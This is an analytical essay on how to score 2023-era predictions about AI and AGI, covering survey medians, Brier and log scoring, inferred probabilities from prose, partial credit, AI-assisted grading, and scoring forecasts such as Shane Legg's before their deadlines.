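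Brian Chau's forecast of less than a 5% chance of AGI by 2043 can't be scored yet and could still prove right. But his main stated reason for it, that AI progress was slowing, was wrong. He was also wrong to tell economists to assume that AI's abilities would stay roughly at their 2023 level. AI at the end of 2026 can help with open mathematics problems, which makes it far more capable than GPT-4.

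The forecast of 0.4% by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders has held up better, because they were forecasting something much harder to achieve. Suppose the news from 2026 made their first two steps certain, which is generous given Epoch's results. Those steps were good enough algorithms (60%) and AI that learns skills faster than people (40%), so dividing 0.4% by 0.6 and 0.4 gives a new forecast of 1.7%. If AI also becomes cheap enough to run, which they gave a 16% chance, the forecast rises to about 10%.

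The "under 1%" estimate therefore looks too confident, but better software alone changes it very little. The estimate rests mostly on doubts about running costs, robots, chips and power, and test scores provide little evidence about those. Anyone who thinks the forecast is badly wrong must also disagree with its assumptions about the physical economy.

### How far the expert medians have moved

The table adds a 2016 survey of AI researchers to the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Its dates come from Asterisk and from Grace and colleagues.

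| Survey | Every task, 50% chance by | Every occupation, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The median forecast for when AI could do every task barely moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years in the one year that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to Sarma and colleagues, the 2023 survey was still the most recent large one in early 2026, so nobody knows how far this group's median has moved since.

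Metaculus has a harder question about "general AI", which includes robotics. In October 2025, the median forecast for that question was June 2033, and the forecast for Anthony's weak AGI question was October 2027. By July 2026, the general AI forecast had moved up to November 2030, while the weak AGI forecast had changed by only six weeks. That fits the idea that the weak AGI question now depends more on whether anyone runs the tests than on what AI can do.

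Survey results depend as much on who answers as on when they answer. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, half of the 421 participants expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. The researchers' median, under the same definition, was 17 years later. The organisers had recruited participants mainly through social media and an AI newsletter, and three-quarters of the participants put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%.

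### Why the loud predictions were too high and the panels too low

Taylor's review of predictions about 2025 seems to contradict the tournament. She concluded that the predictions mostly overestimated AI, though she warned of a selection effect. Of the 12 she judged, nine failed because AI did less than the speaker expected. These nine included a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and a claim that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

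Of the other three predictions, Marcus's was correct. He had predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks in a bet he had made. The second, about training methods, was partly correct. Taylor marked the third, her 2023 guess about a word puzzle, false because she had underestimated AI.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the "loudest" predictions and finds a similar result: one hit and four misses. The hit was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

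Selection explains much of the difference, because striking quotes come from the most excited people, who can be wrong even when progress is fast. The tournament's forecasters also made their predictions before ChatGPT, while most of the people on Taylor's list spoke in 2024 or 2025, after years of rapid progress had raised their expectations.

The two groups were also predicting different things. The tournament's surprises were test scores, while many of the failed predictions on Taylor's list were about AGI, jobs or AI writing most of the world's code, which require AI to work reliably outside a test. The 421 people who made forecasts for 2025 had the advantage of knowing about recent progress and answering clear questions, and their median forecasts were fairly close on most of the tests.

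| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

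The revenue row doesn't fit a general pattern of people underestimating AI's abilities and overestimating its effects. Even a group that expected very fast progress predicted only about half of what customers would spend on AI, in a year when most of the bold claims about its effects on work failed. An outdated starting figure in the survey caused part of the error, but Epoch AI's analysis found that it couldn't explain all of it.

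## Scoring vague predictions with numbers

If predictions are only marked true or false, a forecaster who was 55% sure of something false gets the same verdict as one who was 99% sure, although the second made a much worse mistake. A numerical score can reflect this difference. Each prediction's score is calculated from the probability p that the forecaster gave and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Few of the 2023 predictions about AI came with a probability, and people still disagree about some of the outcomes, so an assessor often has to estimate both.

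### Why honest probabilities score best

Forecasters mostly use one of two scores:

- Brier score = (p − y)²
- Log score = ln(p) if the event happened, or ln(1 − p) if it didn't

A perfect forecast gets a Brier score and a log score of zero. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance gets a Brier score of 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The log scores in the same two cases are −0.22 and −1.61.

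Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they believe. Absolute error, the distance between p and y, doesn't have this property. The table shows the average scores that someone who believes an event is 70% likely should expect from stating different probabilities.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
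|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance gets the best expected Brier and log scores by stating 70%, but the best expected absolute error by stating 100%. If someone believes the probability is q and states p, their expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero when p = q, so stating the real belief minimizes the score. The expected absolute error is q + p(1 − 2q). If q is above one half, this falls steadily as p rises, so the forecaster can lower it by exaggerating.

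The Brier and log scores differ most when a very confident forecaster is wrong. If an event doesn't happen, raising the forecast from 90% to 99% raises the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the log score from −2.3 to −4.6. At 100%, the Brier score is 1 and the log score is minus infinity, which no later success can offset. For statements like "AGI by September 2024", an assessor has to guess whether the speaker meant 95%, 99% or 100%. The Brier score is safer here because it depends much less on that guess.

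Published scores don't all follow the same conventions. *Rating my AI predictions*, a review of seven forecasts from March 2023, gives a log score of 0.519, which must have its sign reversed. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) defines the Brier score as a sum over both outcomes, which doubles it. But in its example of a forecaster who was 60% sure that Bashar al-Assad would stay in power, the paper gives a score of 0.16 if he stays, while its own formula gives 0.32.

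### Baselines and calibration

A Brier score means little without a baseline. The seven forecasts in *Rating my AI predictions* scored 0.1575, which is better than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50% to everything. But that baseline is easy to beat if most of the events are unlikely.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models' forecasts on 1,499 questions about current affairs, 29% of which resolved Yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, scored 0.179, which is 28% better than always answering 50%. However, about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus have resolved Yes, and someone who knew only that and answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.21. Flash beat that baseline by only about 13%, while Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, scored 0.134 and beat it by about 35%.

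Calibration is a separate test. An assessor groups the forecasts by stated probability and compares that probability with how often the events in each group happened. If events called 80% likely happened 60% of the time, the gap for that group is 0.2. A well-calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily useful, because someone who gave each of those 1,499 questions a 29% chance would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

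Measuring calibration also takes many forecasts. Suppose events happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first has a better Brier score by only 0.01 on average. Luck on individual questions has a much larger effect, so the expected difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. Nobody in the 2023 debate made anywhere near that many checkable predictions about AI, so an individual commentator's score mostly reflects a few hits and misses.

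### Getting probabilities out of prose

Lehner and colleagues devised the inferred probability method to score documents whose authors gave no numbers. It has four steps:

1. **Extract the events.** Using a written protocol, someone lists the future events that a document mentions and keeps the original wording, however vague. Events that depend on other events are left off the list.
2. **Infer the probabilities.** Several readers each write down the probability they think the document expresses, whatever they believe themselves. The assessor averages their answers.
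3. **Judge the outcomes.** Other people, the raters, research what happened. They see each event in the past tense, without the document or any hint of whether it predicted the event. They can answer that they don't know.
4. **Score.** The assessor now has a p and a y for each event and can apply any of the usual measures.

The separation in the third step matters most, because a rater who knows that Elon Musk made a prediction may score it more harshly or more generously depending on what they think of him.

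Lehner and colleagues illustrate the steps with a January 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq. They count one of its sentences as two events because it mentions two possible effects of outside actors.

| Event by mid-2009 | Average inferred probability | Raters | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab groups in Kirkuk violently resist Kurdish encroachment | 0.88 | Yes, don't know | 0.12 |
| Outside actors are not a major driver of violence | 0.83 | No, don't know | 0.83 |
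| Outside actors are not a major driver of stability | 0.83 | Yes, don't know | 0.17 |
| Syria shelters exiled Iraqi Baathists | 0.85 | Yes, yes | 0.15 |
| Syria does too little to stop foreign fighters | 0.85 | Yes, yes | 0.15 |
| Turkey eliminates a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq | 0.50 | Yes, no | None |

If one rater didn't know, the other's answer was enough. The five errors average 0.28, although the paper prints 0.33. The raters contradicted each other on Turkey, and the three readers had also disagreed, inferring probabilities of 70%, 50% and 30%. The document said only that Turkey was "determined" to eliminate the haven. Some readers evidently took this as a forecast and others as a description of what Turkey wanted. Company announcements about replacing staff with AI have the same ambiguity.

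### The trial on 14 documents

The full trial covered 14 documents, nine from the private intelligence firm Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's, and two US National Intelligence Estimates. They contained 237 events. Three people read all 14, and the correlation between their inferred probabilities was 0.702, where 1 would mean identical answers. When two raters both gave a definite verdict on an event, they agreed 79% of the time. Lehner and colleagues could settle 187 events, of which 115 had happened and 72 hadn't.

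Lehner and colleagues considered the mean absolute error of 0.356 high, since always answering 50% would give 0.50. Even that comparison makes the documents look better than they should, because someone who called every event certain would have been wrong about 72 of 187, for a mean absolute error of 0.385, nearly as good as the analysts. On the Brier score, that person would get 0.385, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Lehner and colleagues chose absolute error because it is easy to understand, and they don't claim it is a proper score.

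Calibration was much better. The average gap between the inferred probabilities and how often the events happened was 0.11, or 0.134 if every probability level counts equally regardless of how many events it contains.

The same forecasts can have large errors and good calibration because an error score depends heavily on which events people choose to discuss. Analysts writing a short document leave out the obvious and prefer to write about things that will probably happen. As a result, 61% of the settled forecasts had inferred probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9. If every event had a true chance of 75% and the analysts forecast exactly that, their mean absolute error would still be 0.375. Commentators on AI also choose their own subjects, and someone who writes only about uncertain events will look less accurate than someone who predicts near-certain ones. The fairest remedy is to score everyone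 on the same questions, which is possible for a survey but rarely for a set of quotations.

Readers who already know what happened might infer higher probabilities for events that occurred, but the trial gives some reassurance about this. For three Stratfor documents, readers made their inferences at the start of the forecast period. The average calibration gap for these forecasts was 0.13, against 0.15 for the Stratfor documents that people read years later. If hindsight had helped, the later gap should have been smaller. The comparison uses different documents, so it can't rule out a small effect, and Lehner and colleagues recommend including some readers who know nothing about the subject.

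The raters could also be wrong. They agreed 79% of the time, which is about what two independent raters would reach if each were right 88% of the time. Correcting for these errors made little difference. At the 0.9 level, for instance, the raters judged that 41 of 51 events (80%) had happened, and the correction raised this to 84%.

### The 50 events that dropped out

That leaves 50 events, 21% of the total, without a usable verdict. Dropping them is harmless only if they resemble the rest. The share of events that came true would rise from 61% to 70% if all 50 had happened, and fall to 49% if none had. Assuming the readers gave them about the same average probability as the others, roughly 0.66, the mean absolute error would be between 0.35 and 0.42. The error could therefore be well above 0.356 but hardly any lower.

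Dropping disputed predictions can also favour vague writers. Suppose two pundits each make ten predictions at 80%, and six of each pundit's predictions come true. The first words all ten precisely and gets an average Brier score of 0.28. The second happens to word the four failures so loosely that nobody can agree on whether they came true. If an assessor drops those four, the second pundit gets a much better score, 0.04, only because of the vague wording. An assessor should at least print the number of dropped predictions beside the score. Another option is to keep them and enter an outcome of one half.

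### Outcomes between true and false

If y can be any number from 0 to 1, there are two natural ways to extend the Brier score:

- Distance: (p − y)²
- Average: y(1 − p)² + (1 − y)p²

The distance version squares the difference between the forecast and the partial outcome, y. The average version scores the forecast once as if the event had happened and once as if it hadn't, then averages the two scores with weights y and 1 − y. For a forecast of 80% and an outcome of 0.5, the distance version gives 0.3² = 0.09, and the average version gives 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34.

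The second score is always larger by y(1 − y), which is 0.25 here, as you can see by multiplying out the brackets. This difference doesn't depend on p, so both versions rank forecasters in the same order if they all forecast the same event.

The distance and average versions can rank forecasters differently when the forecasters chose different events, as is usual with quotations. Suppose one person is 95% sure of something that turns out half true, and another is 60% sure of something that turns out false. The first person scores better on the distance version (0.20 against 0.36) but worse on the average version (0.45 against 0.36).

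The distance version suits an outcome that really is a fraction, such as the share of a country's regions where unemployment rose. The average version is better when the fraction stands for doubt about whether the claim came true, because a forecast of 50% isn't exactly right just because the claim is true on half its readings. The log score can be averaged in the same way, giving y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

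### Partial credit in practice

Most people who grade AI predictions use a simpler method. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of its 69 graded predictions, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. Its hit rate is 48% if only full hits count, and 57% if partial hits count as half.

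A partial means that the direction was right but a condition failed, for example because the predicted trend came from a different company. The two ways of counting usually give similar results, but the 2025 predictions, with two hits, five partials and three misses, score 20% without partial credit and 45% with it. The authors grade their own work and advise readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion". They are strict about dates, however. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within the year, and they kept this as a miss even after it came true later.

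A Brier score can't be calculated from a hit rate alone, because a hit rate contains no probabilities. Scoring the State of AI Report as if every prediction had been made with 100% confidence would give 0.43 on the average version, much worse than always answering 50%. That would be unfair, because the report deliberately picks unlikely events, and a 57% hit rate would be excellent if most people had given those events a 20% chance.

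One way to allow for this is to grade difficulty as well. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades its predictions for the first three years on correctness, from 0 to 2, and on difficulty, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something no existing trend suggested. The graded predictions include vague ones, such as "The hype is building" for 2022. The grader spent about an hour on the outcomes and relied mostly on intuition.

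| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Incorrect | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All grades | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column corrects two counts in the original, which prints 8 for partly correct and 6 for incorrect. Its total of 35 is right. Kokotajlo was fully correct on 54% of his predictions, or 67% with half credit for the partly correct ones. The corrected counts give an average correctness of 1.34, not the published 1.43. These errors don't change the conclusion that he did remarkably well for someone writing a year before ChatGPT.

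The grader multiplies correctness by difficulty to get "smartness", which averaged 3.37. Isaac Asimov's predictions averaged 2.50 in an earlier study, but the comparison isn't fair because they were for 36 years ahead on average. The measure also rewards wild guesses. A guess with a 30% chance of being right and a difficulty of 5 scores 3 points on average (0.3 × 2 × 5), while a certain success at difficulty 1 scores 2. A wrong guess loses no points, so anyone who knew the rule would make as many wild guesses as possible. The measure is therefore unsuitable for a contest, but reasonable for judging a story written before the rule existed.

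Partial credit matters even more in Daniel Miessler's *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*. It lists 9 predictions as right, 13 as mostly right, 4 as wrong and 18 as still open. The 26 settled predictions score 35% if "mostly right" earns no credit, 60% if it earns half credit and 85% if it earns full credit. Another 8 statements were not graded because they were too much like opinions.

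### Letting an AI do the grading

Checking predictions is slow, which makes full automation tempting. An expert hired by Bosse and colleagues took 13 minutes per question on average, even with AI assistance.

The person who graded Kokotajlo also had o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, find and grade the predictions. It was fairly good at finding them. It listed 29, of which the grader accepted 23, and it spotted two that the grader had missed. But it merged separate claims and sometimes invented deadlines. Its correctness grades for 2022 and 2023 differed from the human grades by 0.75 on average, on a scale from 0 to 2. Its lack of web access explains some of that gap. It also confidently graded a prediction about 2030, which the lack of web access can't explain.

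Bosse and colleagues got much better results a year later. Three copies of an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and judged each question, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 examined the questions they disagreed on. A human expert then checked 100 randomly chosen answers and found four errors. From this check, the researchers estimate that the system is about 95% accurate.

That figure probably doesn't carry over to the predictions of 2023. The same project drafted 14,073 questions and kept only 1,499, after other AI agents rejected any that looked ambiguous or hard to resolve, as they would have rejected "a god as a servant". Two of the four errors are also worrying, because the system gave a verdict where the expert thought there should be none. The expert thought this of 3 of the 100 questions, and the system caught only one of them. On their own, the Gemini agents would have given a verdict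 on every question in the set, partly because they trusted search snippets without checking whether the source was admissible. With vague predictions, "nobody can tell" is often the correct answer, so a grader that almost never gives it will produce much false precision. For now, AI seems more useful for collecting claims and evidence than for making the final decision.

### Five claims from 2023

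The scorecard below applies the average version of the Brier score to five claims, using the verdicts from the two checks against the record. True counts as 1, probably true as 0.75, partly true or unknown as 0.5, probably false as 0.25 and false as 0. A reading too vague to settle gets no score.

The probabilities are illustrative, because none of the speakers gave one and no panel of readers has inferred them. Flat statements get 95% rather than 100%, since the readers in the trial seldom took a forecast as completely certain. Musk's "I would say" gets 80%. Andreessen, writing as pmarca in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, claimed that AI "cannot cause overall unemployment to rise", which counts as a flat statement. His scores, like the verdicts, cover only the period to November 2026.

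| Claim | Illustrative probability | Strict | Plain | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen: AI won't cause unemployment | 95% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Musk: a great novel, new physics or new technology by November 2026 | 80% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Shapiro: AGI by September 2024 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Mostaque: India's outsourced coders up to level three "gone" by July 2025 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
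| Chen: dead, or served by a god, by November 2026 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | None |

On the strict and plain readings, Andreessen comes first, Musk second, and the other three tie for last. On the lenient reading, Musk comes first and Andreessen last. Only the definition of the event changes between columns, not the speakers' words or the facts, so the assessor has to choose the main reading beforehand. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, uses the reading that a careful person would have taken from the essay at the time, even if a safer one is available in hindsight. Its author admits that this choice affected the only "Wrong" verdict.

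The 0.34 for Musk is also a placeholder. It will become 0.04 if physicists and engineers agree that AI made a real discovery or invention by the deadline, and 0.64 if they decide it didn't. Mostaque's 0.45 is even less informative, because it could become 0.00 or 0.90, depending on Indian payroll records.

Andreessen's plain score is almost perfect, but it shows little skill. A forecaster with no theory who gave every dramatic change a 5% chance would have put 95% on unemployment not rising because of AI and got the same score. That forecaster would also have beaten Shapiro, Mostaque and Chen on the plain reading, with 0.00 against their 0.90. Musk would beat the forecaster, 0.34 to 0.45, but only while his claim remains unsettled.

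### Do the numbers put words in people's mouths?

Musk never said 80%, so he could reasonably object to a score that depends on it. Even with a proper panel, the score depends on who infers the probability. In the trial, one reader's inferred probabilities averaged 0.711 and another's 0.619. If the event didn't happen, the first figure would give a Brier score of 0.51 and the second 0.38.

But the inferred probability measures how likely Musk's words made the outcome sound to his audience, not how likely he privately thought it was, and a public figure is responsible for the impression he gives. For the same reason, the readers shouldn't adjust the probability for a speaker's reputation. According to Rev's transcript, just before asking Musk for a date, the interviewer reminded him that he had "famously" admitted to overstating how quickly things would happen. A sensible listener might therefore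 have believed him less. But if the readers lowered his 80% on that account, the score would then miss some of the overstatement it is meant to detect.

A grader who refuses to assign a number and simply marks Musk's claim "false" has in effect treated it as certain, which attributes more confidence to him than assigning it 80% does. A better answer to the objection is to publish the range of readers' figures and rank two people only if their order stays the same across that range.

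### Should vagueness cost points?

Speakers who give a date and a clear event take a risk that vaguer speakers avoid. It seems fair to reward them, and the simplest way is to penalize vague claims, for instance by adding 0.24 to their Brier scores.

The total mixes accuracy with vagueness. A vague claim that is given a 90% probability and comes true would score 0.01 for error plus a 0.24 penalty for vagueness, or 0.25. A perfectly clear forecast of 50% would also score 0.25, so nobody could tell from the total whether a forecaster was right but vague or clear but uncertain. The size of the penalty is also arbitrary, so an assessor could choose one that makes a disliked speaker lose.

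The average version already penalizes vague predictions made with confidence in some cases. If a claim is true on half of its readings, no probability can bring its score below 0.25. Adding a separate penalty for vagueness would count the same fault twice.

A separate grade for testability avoids this. In the table, a prediction gets one testability point for each part that is clear (event, deadline, probability and source) and half a point for each part that is only partly clear.

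| Prediction | Brier score, plain reading | Testability (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open crowd: US unemployment from 3.5% to just under 4.0% in December 2023 | 0.01 | 4 |
| Musk: novel, physics or technology | 0.34 | 1½ |
| Mostaque: India's outsourced coders | 0.90 | 1½ |
| Andreessen: AI won't cause unemployment | 0.00 | 1 |
| Shapiro: AGI | 0.90 | 1 |
| Chen: dead or served by a god | 0.90 | 1 |
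| Musk: "no job is needed" | None | 0 |

Andreessen gets half a point for the event because the unemployment rate is easy to measure but its cause isn't. He gets another half point for the source because the official statistics are an obvious choice, but he didn't name them. Musk's remark about jobs, which Chloe Taylor reported, has no accuracy score, so an assessor using a penalty system would have to invent one before adding a penalty to it.

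Stating a probability earns only one of the four points. *2023 in AI predictions* quotes John Pressman as giving an 80% chance that within 6 to 12 months most parties would see the problem of aligning AI with human aims as largely solved or on track. He gets 2 out of 4, more than anyone in the table except the Good Judgment crowd. An assessor could compute an accuracy score from his 80% to several decimal places, but only after deciding who "most parties" are and how to find out what they think. The same list includes Jai Bhavnani's prediction that "90%+ of smart contracts will get exploited", where the 90% is a share of contracts, not a measure of his confidence.

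## Scoring a prediction before its deadline

Shane Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. December 2026 is too early to mark that forecast right or wrong, but three of the five years have passed without AGI, which counts against anyone who expected it to come quickly. How much it counts depends on the probability the forecaster gave to AGI not having arrived by then.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends and some of the patients are still alive. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, give a log score for this case, the logarithm of the probability that the patient would live at least that long. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, use the same rule for events such as floods. Both papers reverse the sign so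 that lower is better. With the sign used for log scores here, the rule is:

- Score so far = ln(probability given to "not yet")

If the event comes later, this is also an upper limit on the final log score for predicting the year. The probability that AGI arrives in 2028 is only part of the probability that it arrives after 2026, so its logarithm is lower. The limit doesn't apply to a yes-or-no score. On the question "AGI by the end of 2028?", Legg will get ln(0.5), or −0.69, whether or not AGI arrives by then.

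Scoring only the events that have already happened favours people who expect everything too soon. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products that break down after some months, and two forecasters who both had the best information. One used it correctly, and the other expected every breakdown too early. When the researchers scored only the 21% of products that had failed within four months, the forecaster who expected early breakdowns came out ahead. A list of AI breakthroughs since 2023, checked against who had predicted them, would have the same bias. The log score, which also counts the products still working, ranked the better forecaster first at both six and twelve months. But counting those products is not enough by itself, because another score that did so still favoured the forecaster who expected early breakdowns.

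The assessor also has to choose the scoring date fairly. Jonkers and colleagues assume that when the observation period ends gives no extra information about when the event will come. Publishing a scorecard because a company has just postponed its best model breaks that assumption.

### One date and a constant rate

Legg gave one date and one probability, so he didn't say how the 50% was spread over the five years. The simplest way to fill the gap is to assume a constant rate, meaning that as long as AGI hasn't arrived, it is as likely to arrive in the next month as in any later one. If a forecaster gives probability P to arrival within D years, then:

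- Yearly rate: r = −ln(1 − P) ÷ D
- Probability of "not yet" after t years: e^(−rt)

Legg spoke in late October 2023, about 5.18 years before the end of 2028, so his rate is 0.693 ÷ 5.18, or about 0.134 a year. By 6 December 2026, 3.11 years had passed, and e^(−0.134 × 3.11) is about 0.66. The table compares him with two hypothetical forecasters. All three predict AGI on the plain reading, and AGI in that sense hasn't arrived.

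| Forecast made in 2023 | Probability given to no AGI by December 2026 | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| 90% within three years | 10% | −2.30 |
| 50% by the end of 2028 (Legg) | 66% | −0.42 |
| 1% by 2043 | 99.8% | −0.002 |

Suppose a reader in 2023 thought Legg's view and the sceptic's equally likely to be right. With no other evidence, the reader should now give Legg's view a probability of 0.66 ÷ (0.66 + 0.998), or about 40%, a modest drop after three years. If the reader had started with even odds between the sceptic and the person who said 90%, that person's view would now have a probability of 9%.

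### Forecasts that expect a late surge

A constant rate poorly describes the view that AI will improve slowly and then very fast. Suppose a forecaster also gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2028, but thinks the rate doubles every year. Most of that 50% then falls in 2027 and 2028, and the forecast implies an 86% chance of no AGI by December 2026.

Legg's 2011 blog post gave a whole log-normal curve, so the constant-rate assumption can be checked in his case. AGI hadn't arrived by October 2023, and removing the part of the curve before then leaves a probability of about 49.5% that it arrives by the end of 2028, almost exactly what he told Patel. The same curve gives a probability of about 69% that AGI won't have arrived by December 2026, so the constant rate isn't far wrong for him.

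| Shape of the forecast | No AGI by December 2026 | AGI by the end of 2028, given none so far |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 66% | 24% |
| Legg's 2011 curve | 69% | 27% |
| Rate doubles every year | 86% | 42% |

The last column shows the chance each forecaster should now give if the only news is that AGI hasn't arrived. Someone who expected a late surge should have lowered their estimate only a little so far, but should lower it much more if the next two years also pass without AGI.

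Taggart and colleagues also have a rule for people who give only a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The rule needs no assumption about the rate. The penalty is zero until the date passes, then grows by half a year for every year of delay. Legg's penalty is still zero. In July 2023, the Metaculus crowd's median for "weak AGI" was January 2026, so its penalty was about three months by July 2026. No such rule works for an average date, because an average depends on how late the latest outcomes might be, which nobody has observed yet.

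Early rankings can also reverse. In the simulation, one forecaster had more information but expected breakdowns later than they happened, while another had less but used it correctly. By one of the scores Taggart and colleagues used, the better-informed forecaster was ahead after six months but behind after twelve. The ranking of AI forecasters in 2026 may also change by 2030, even if nobody revises a forecast.

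### Progress can count the other way

AI's large advances between 2023 and 2026 are also evidence, because someone who expected AGI by 2028 would have found them less surprising than someone who thought it was generations away. If those advances were twice as likely on Legg's view as on the sceptic's, a reader who started at even odds should now be at 57% for Legg, instead of the 40% implied by AGI's failure to arrive alone. If they were only about 1.5 times as likely, the two pieces of evidence would cancel out and the reader would be back at even odds.

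Nobody can measure that ratio, but a good way to estimate it is to compare what each side expected along the way. Legg expected models to become more factual and much more "multimodal", meaning able to handle images and video as well as text. A good part of this has come true, as shown by AI agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. But this barely favors his forecast over that of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who gave "transformative AGI" a 0.4% chance by 2043. They also expected "stunning advancements in AI", and said that language models as good as people at reading and writing would not meet their definition.

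Their event is also harder than Legg's, so both forecasts could turn out well. The 40% applies only to a sceptic who meant the same event as Legg.

Assuming a constant rate, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast implies a 99.9% chance that the event would not happen by December 2026. The most bullish judge of the essay contest they entered gave the event a 45% chance by 2043, which implies about a 90% chance of it not happening by December 2026. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get an almost perfect score, but three and a half years without the event is little evidence of which forecast is right.

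Their reasoning can be tested sooner. They estimated that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and expected it to improve by no more than about 100 times within 15 years. If hardware became 100 times more cost-efficient by 2030, there would be good reason to doubt their forecast long before 2043.

### Job claims that are still open

Ben Goertzel's remark about AI making 80% of jobs obsolete was interpreted as a forecast with a probability of roughly 75% by May 2028. Assuming a constant rate, that implies a probability of about 37% that it would not have happened by December 2026. It almost certainly hasn't, given how often the best models still fail at office work, so the forecast scores −1.0. This score depends on both an inferred probability and an assumed rate, so it deserves less weight than Legg's, which depends only on an assumed rate.

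The method suits events that happen at a particular moment. Arvind Krishna expected AI and automation to replace 30% of about 26,000 roles at IBM by May 2028, which would happen gradually, so the assessor should check the pace instead. If IBM leaves 5% to 6% of the roles unfilled each year, around 5,000 should be gone by now. A figure of 1,000 would count against the prediction, and 7,000 would nearly fulfil it.

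Guive Assadi's 2025 forecast, recorded by jessicata, is easier to follow. Assadi gave less than a 30% chance to six months of US unemployment above 10% within five years. If the risk is constant over that period, this implies at least an 87% chance of no such spell by December 2026, whichever month of 2025 the forecast dates from. That calculation doesn't use the monthly unemployment figures. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so a six-month spell above 10% can't be complete before the middle of 2027, which leaves less time for one to occur before the deadline.

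### Why "could arrive this decade" gets almost no score

OpenAI wrote in July 2023 that superintelligence "could arrive this decade". If "could" means a 5% chance by the end of 2029, the prediction implies a 97% chance of no superintelligence by now, and its score is −0.03. If "could" means 50%, the figures are 69% and −0.37. The score therefore depends almost entirely on how the reader interprets "could". OpenAI did name an event and a rough deadline, so the prediction would be easy to score if the company had added a percentage.

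### Excuses, and when to accept them

Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reports almost 20 years of forecasts by political and economic experts. Each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position, according to Collins (*Expert Political judgment*). Tetlock also recorded how the experts defended themselves when they were wrong. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, lists seven of these defences. The right-hand column below gives a proposed test for each.

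| Excuse | Fair if |
|---|---|
| The test was flawed, or its conditions were not met | The forecaster stated the condition beforehand |
| An outside shock intervened | The shock was unlikely, and would plausibly have stopped the event |
| It nearly happened | A measure chosen beforehand came close, and rivals get the same allowance |
| Only the timing was off | The forecaster gave a range of dates, and the event falls inside it |
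| Nobody can predict such things | The forecaster said so at the time and gave modest odds |
| It was the right mistake to make | The forecaster offered it as a warning, and a false alarm was cheap |
| It was bad luck | The stated probability left room for failure |

Dario Amodei could fairly have excused a miss by citing a failed condition, because he said in advance that his forecast assumed no slowdown for safety reasons. Legg likewise assumed for his 2011 curve that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". The assessor should drop a prediction if one of its stated conditions fails, but ignore any condition first stated after the deadline.

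Legg could also reasonably blame luck if his prediction fails. He joked that if people called him wrong in 2029, he would reply, "Come on, I said 50% chance." Someone who said 95% could plausibly blame luck for one failure, but three independent failures at 95% would be a 1 in 8,000 coincidence, so overconfidence is the likelier explanation.

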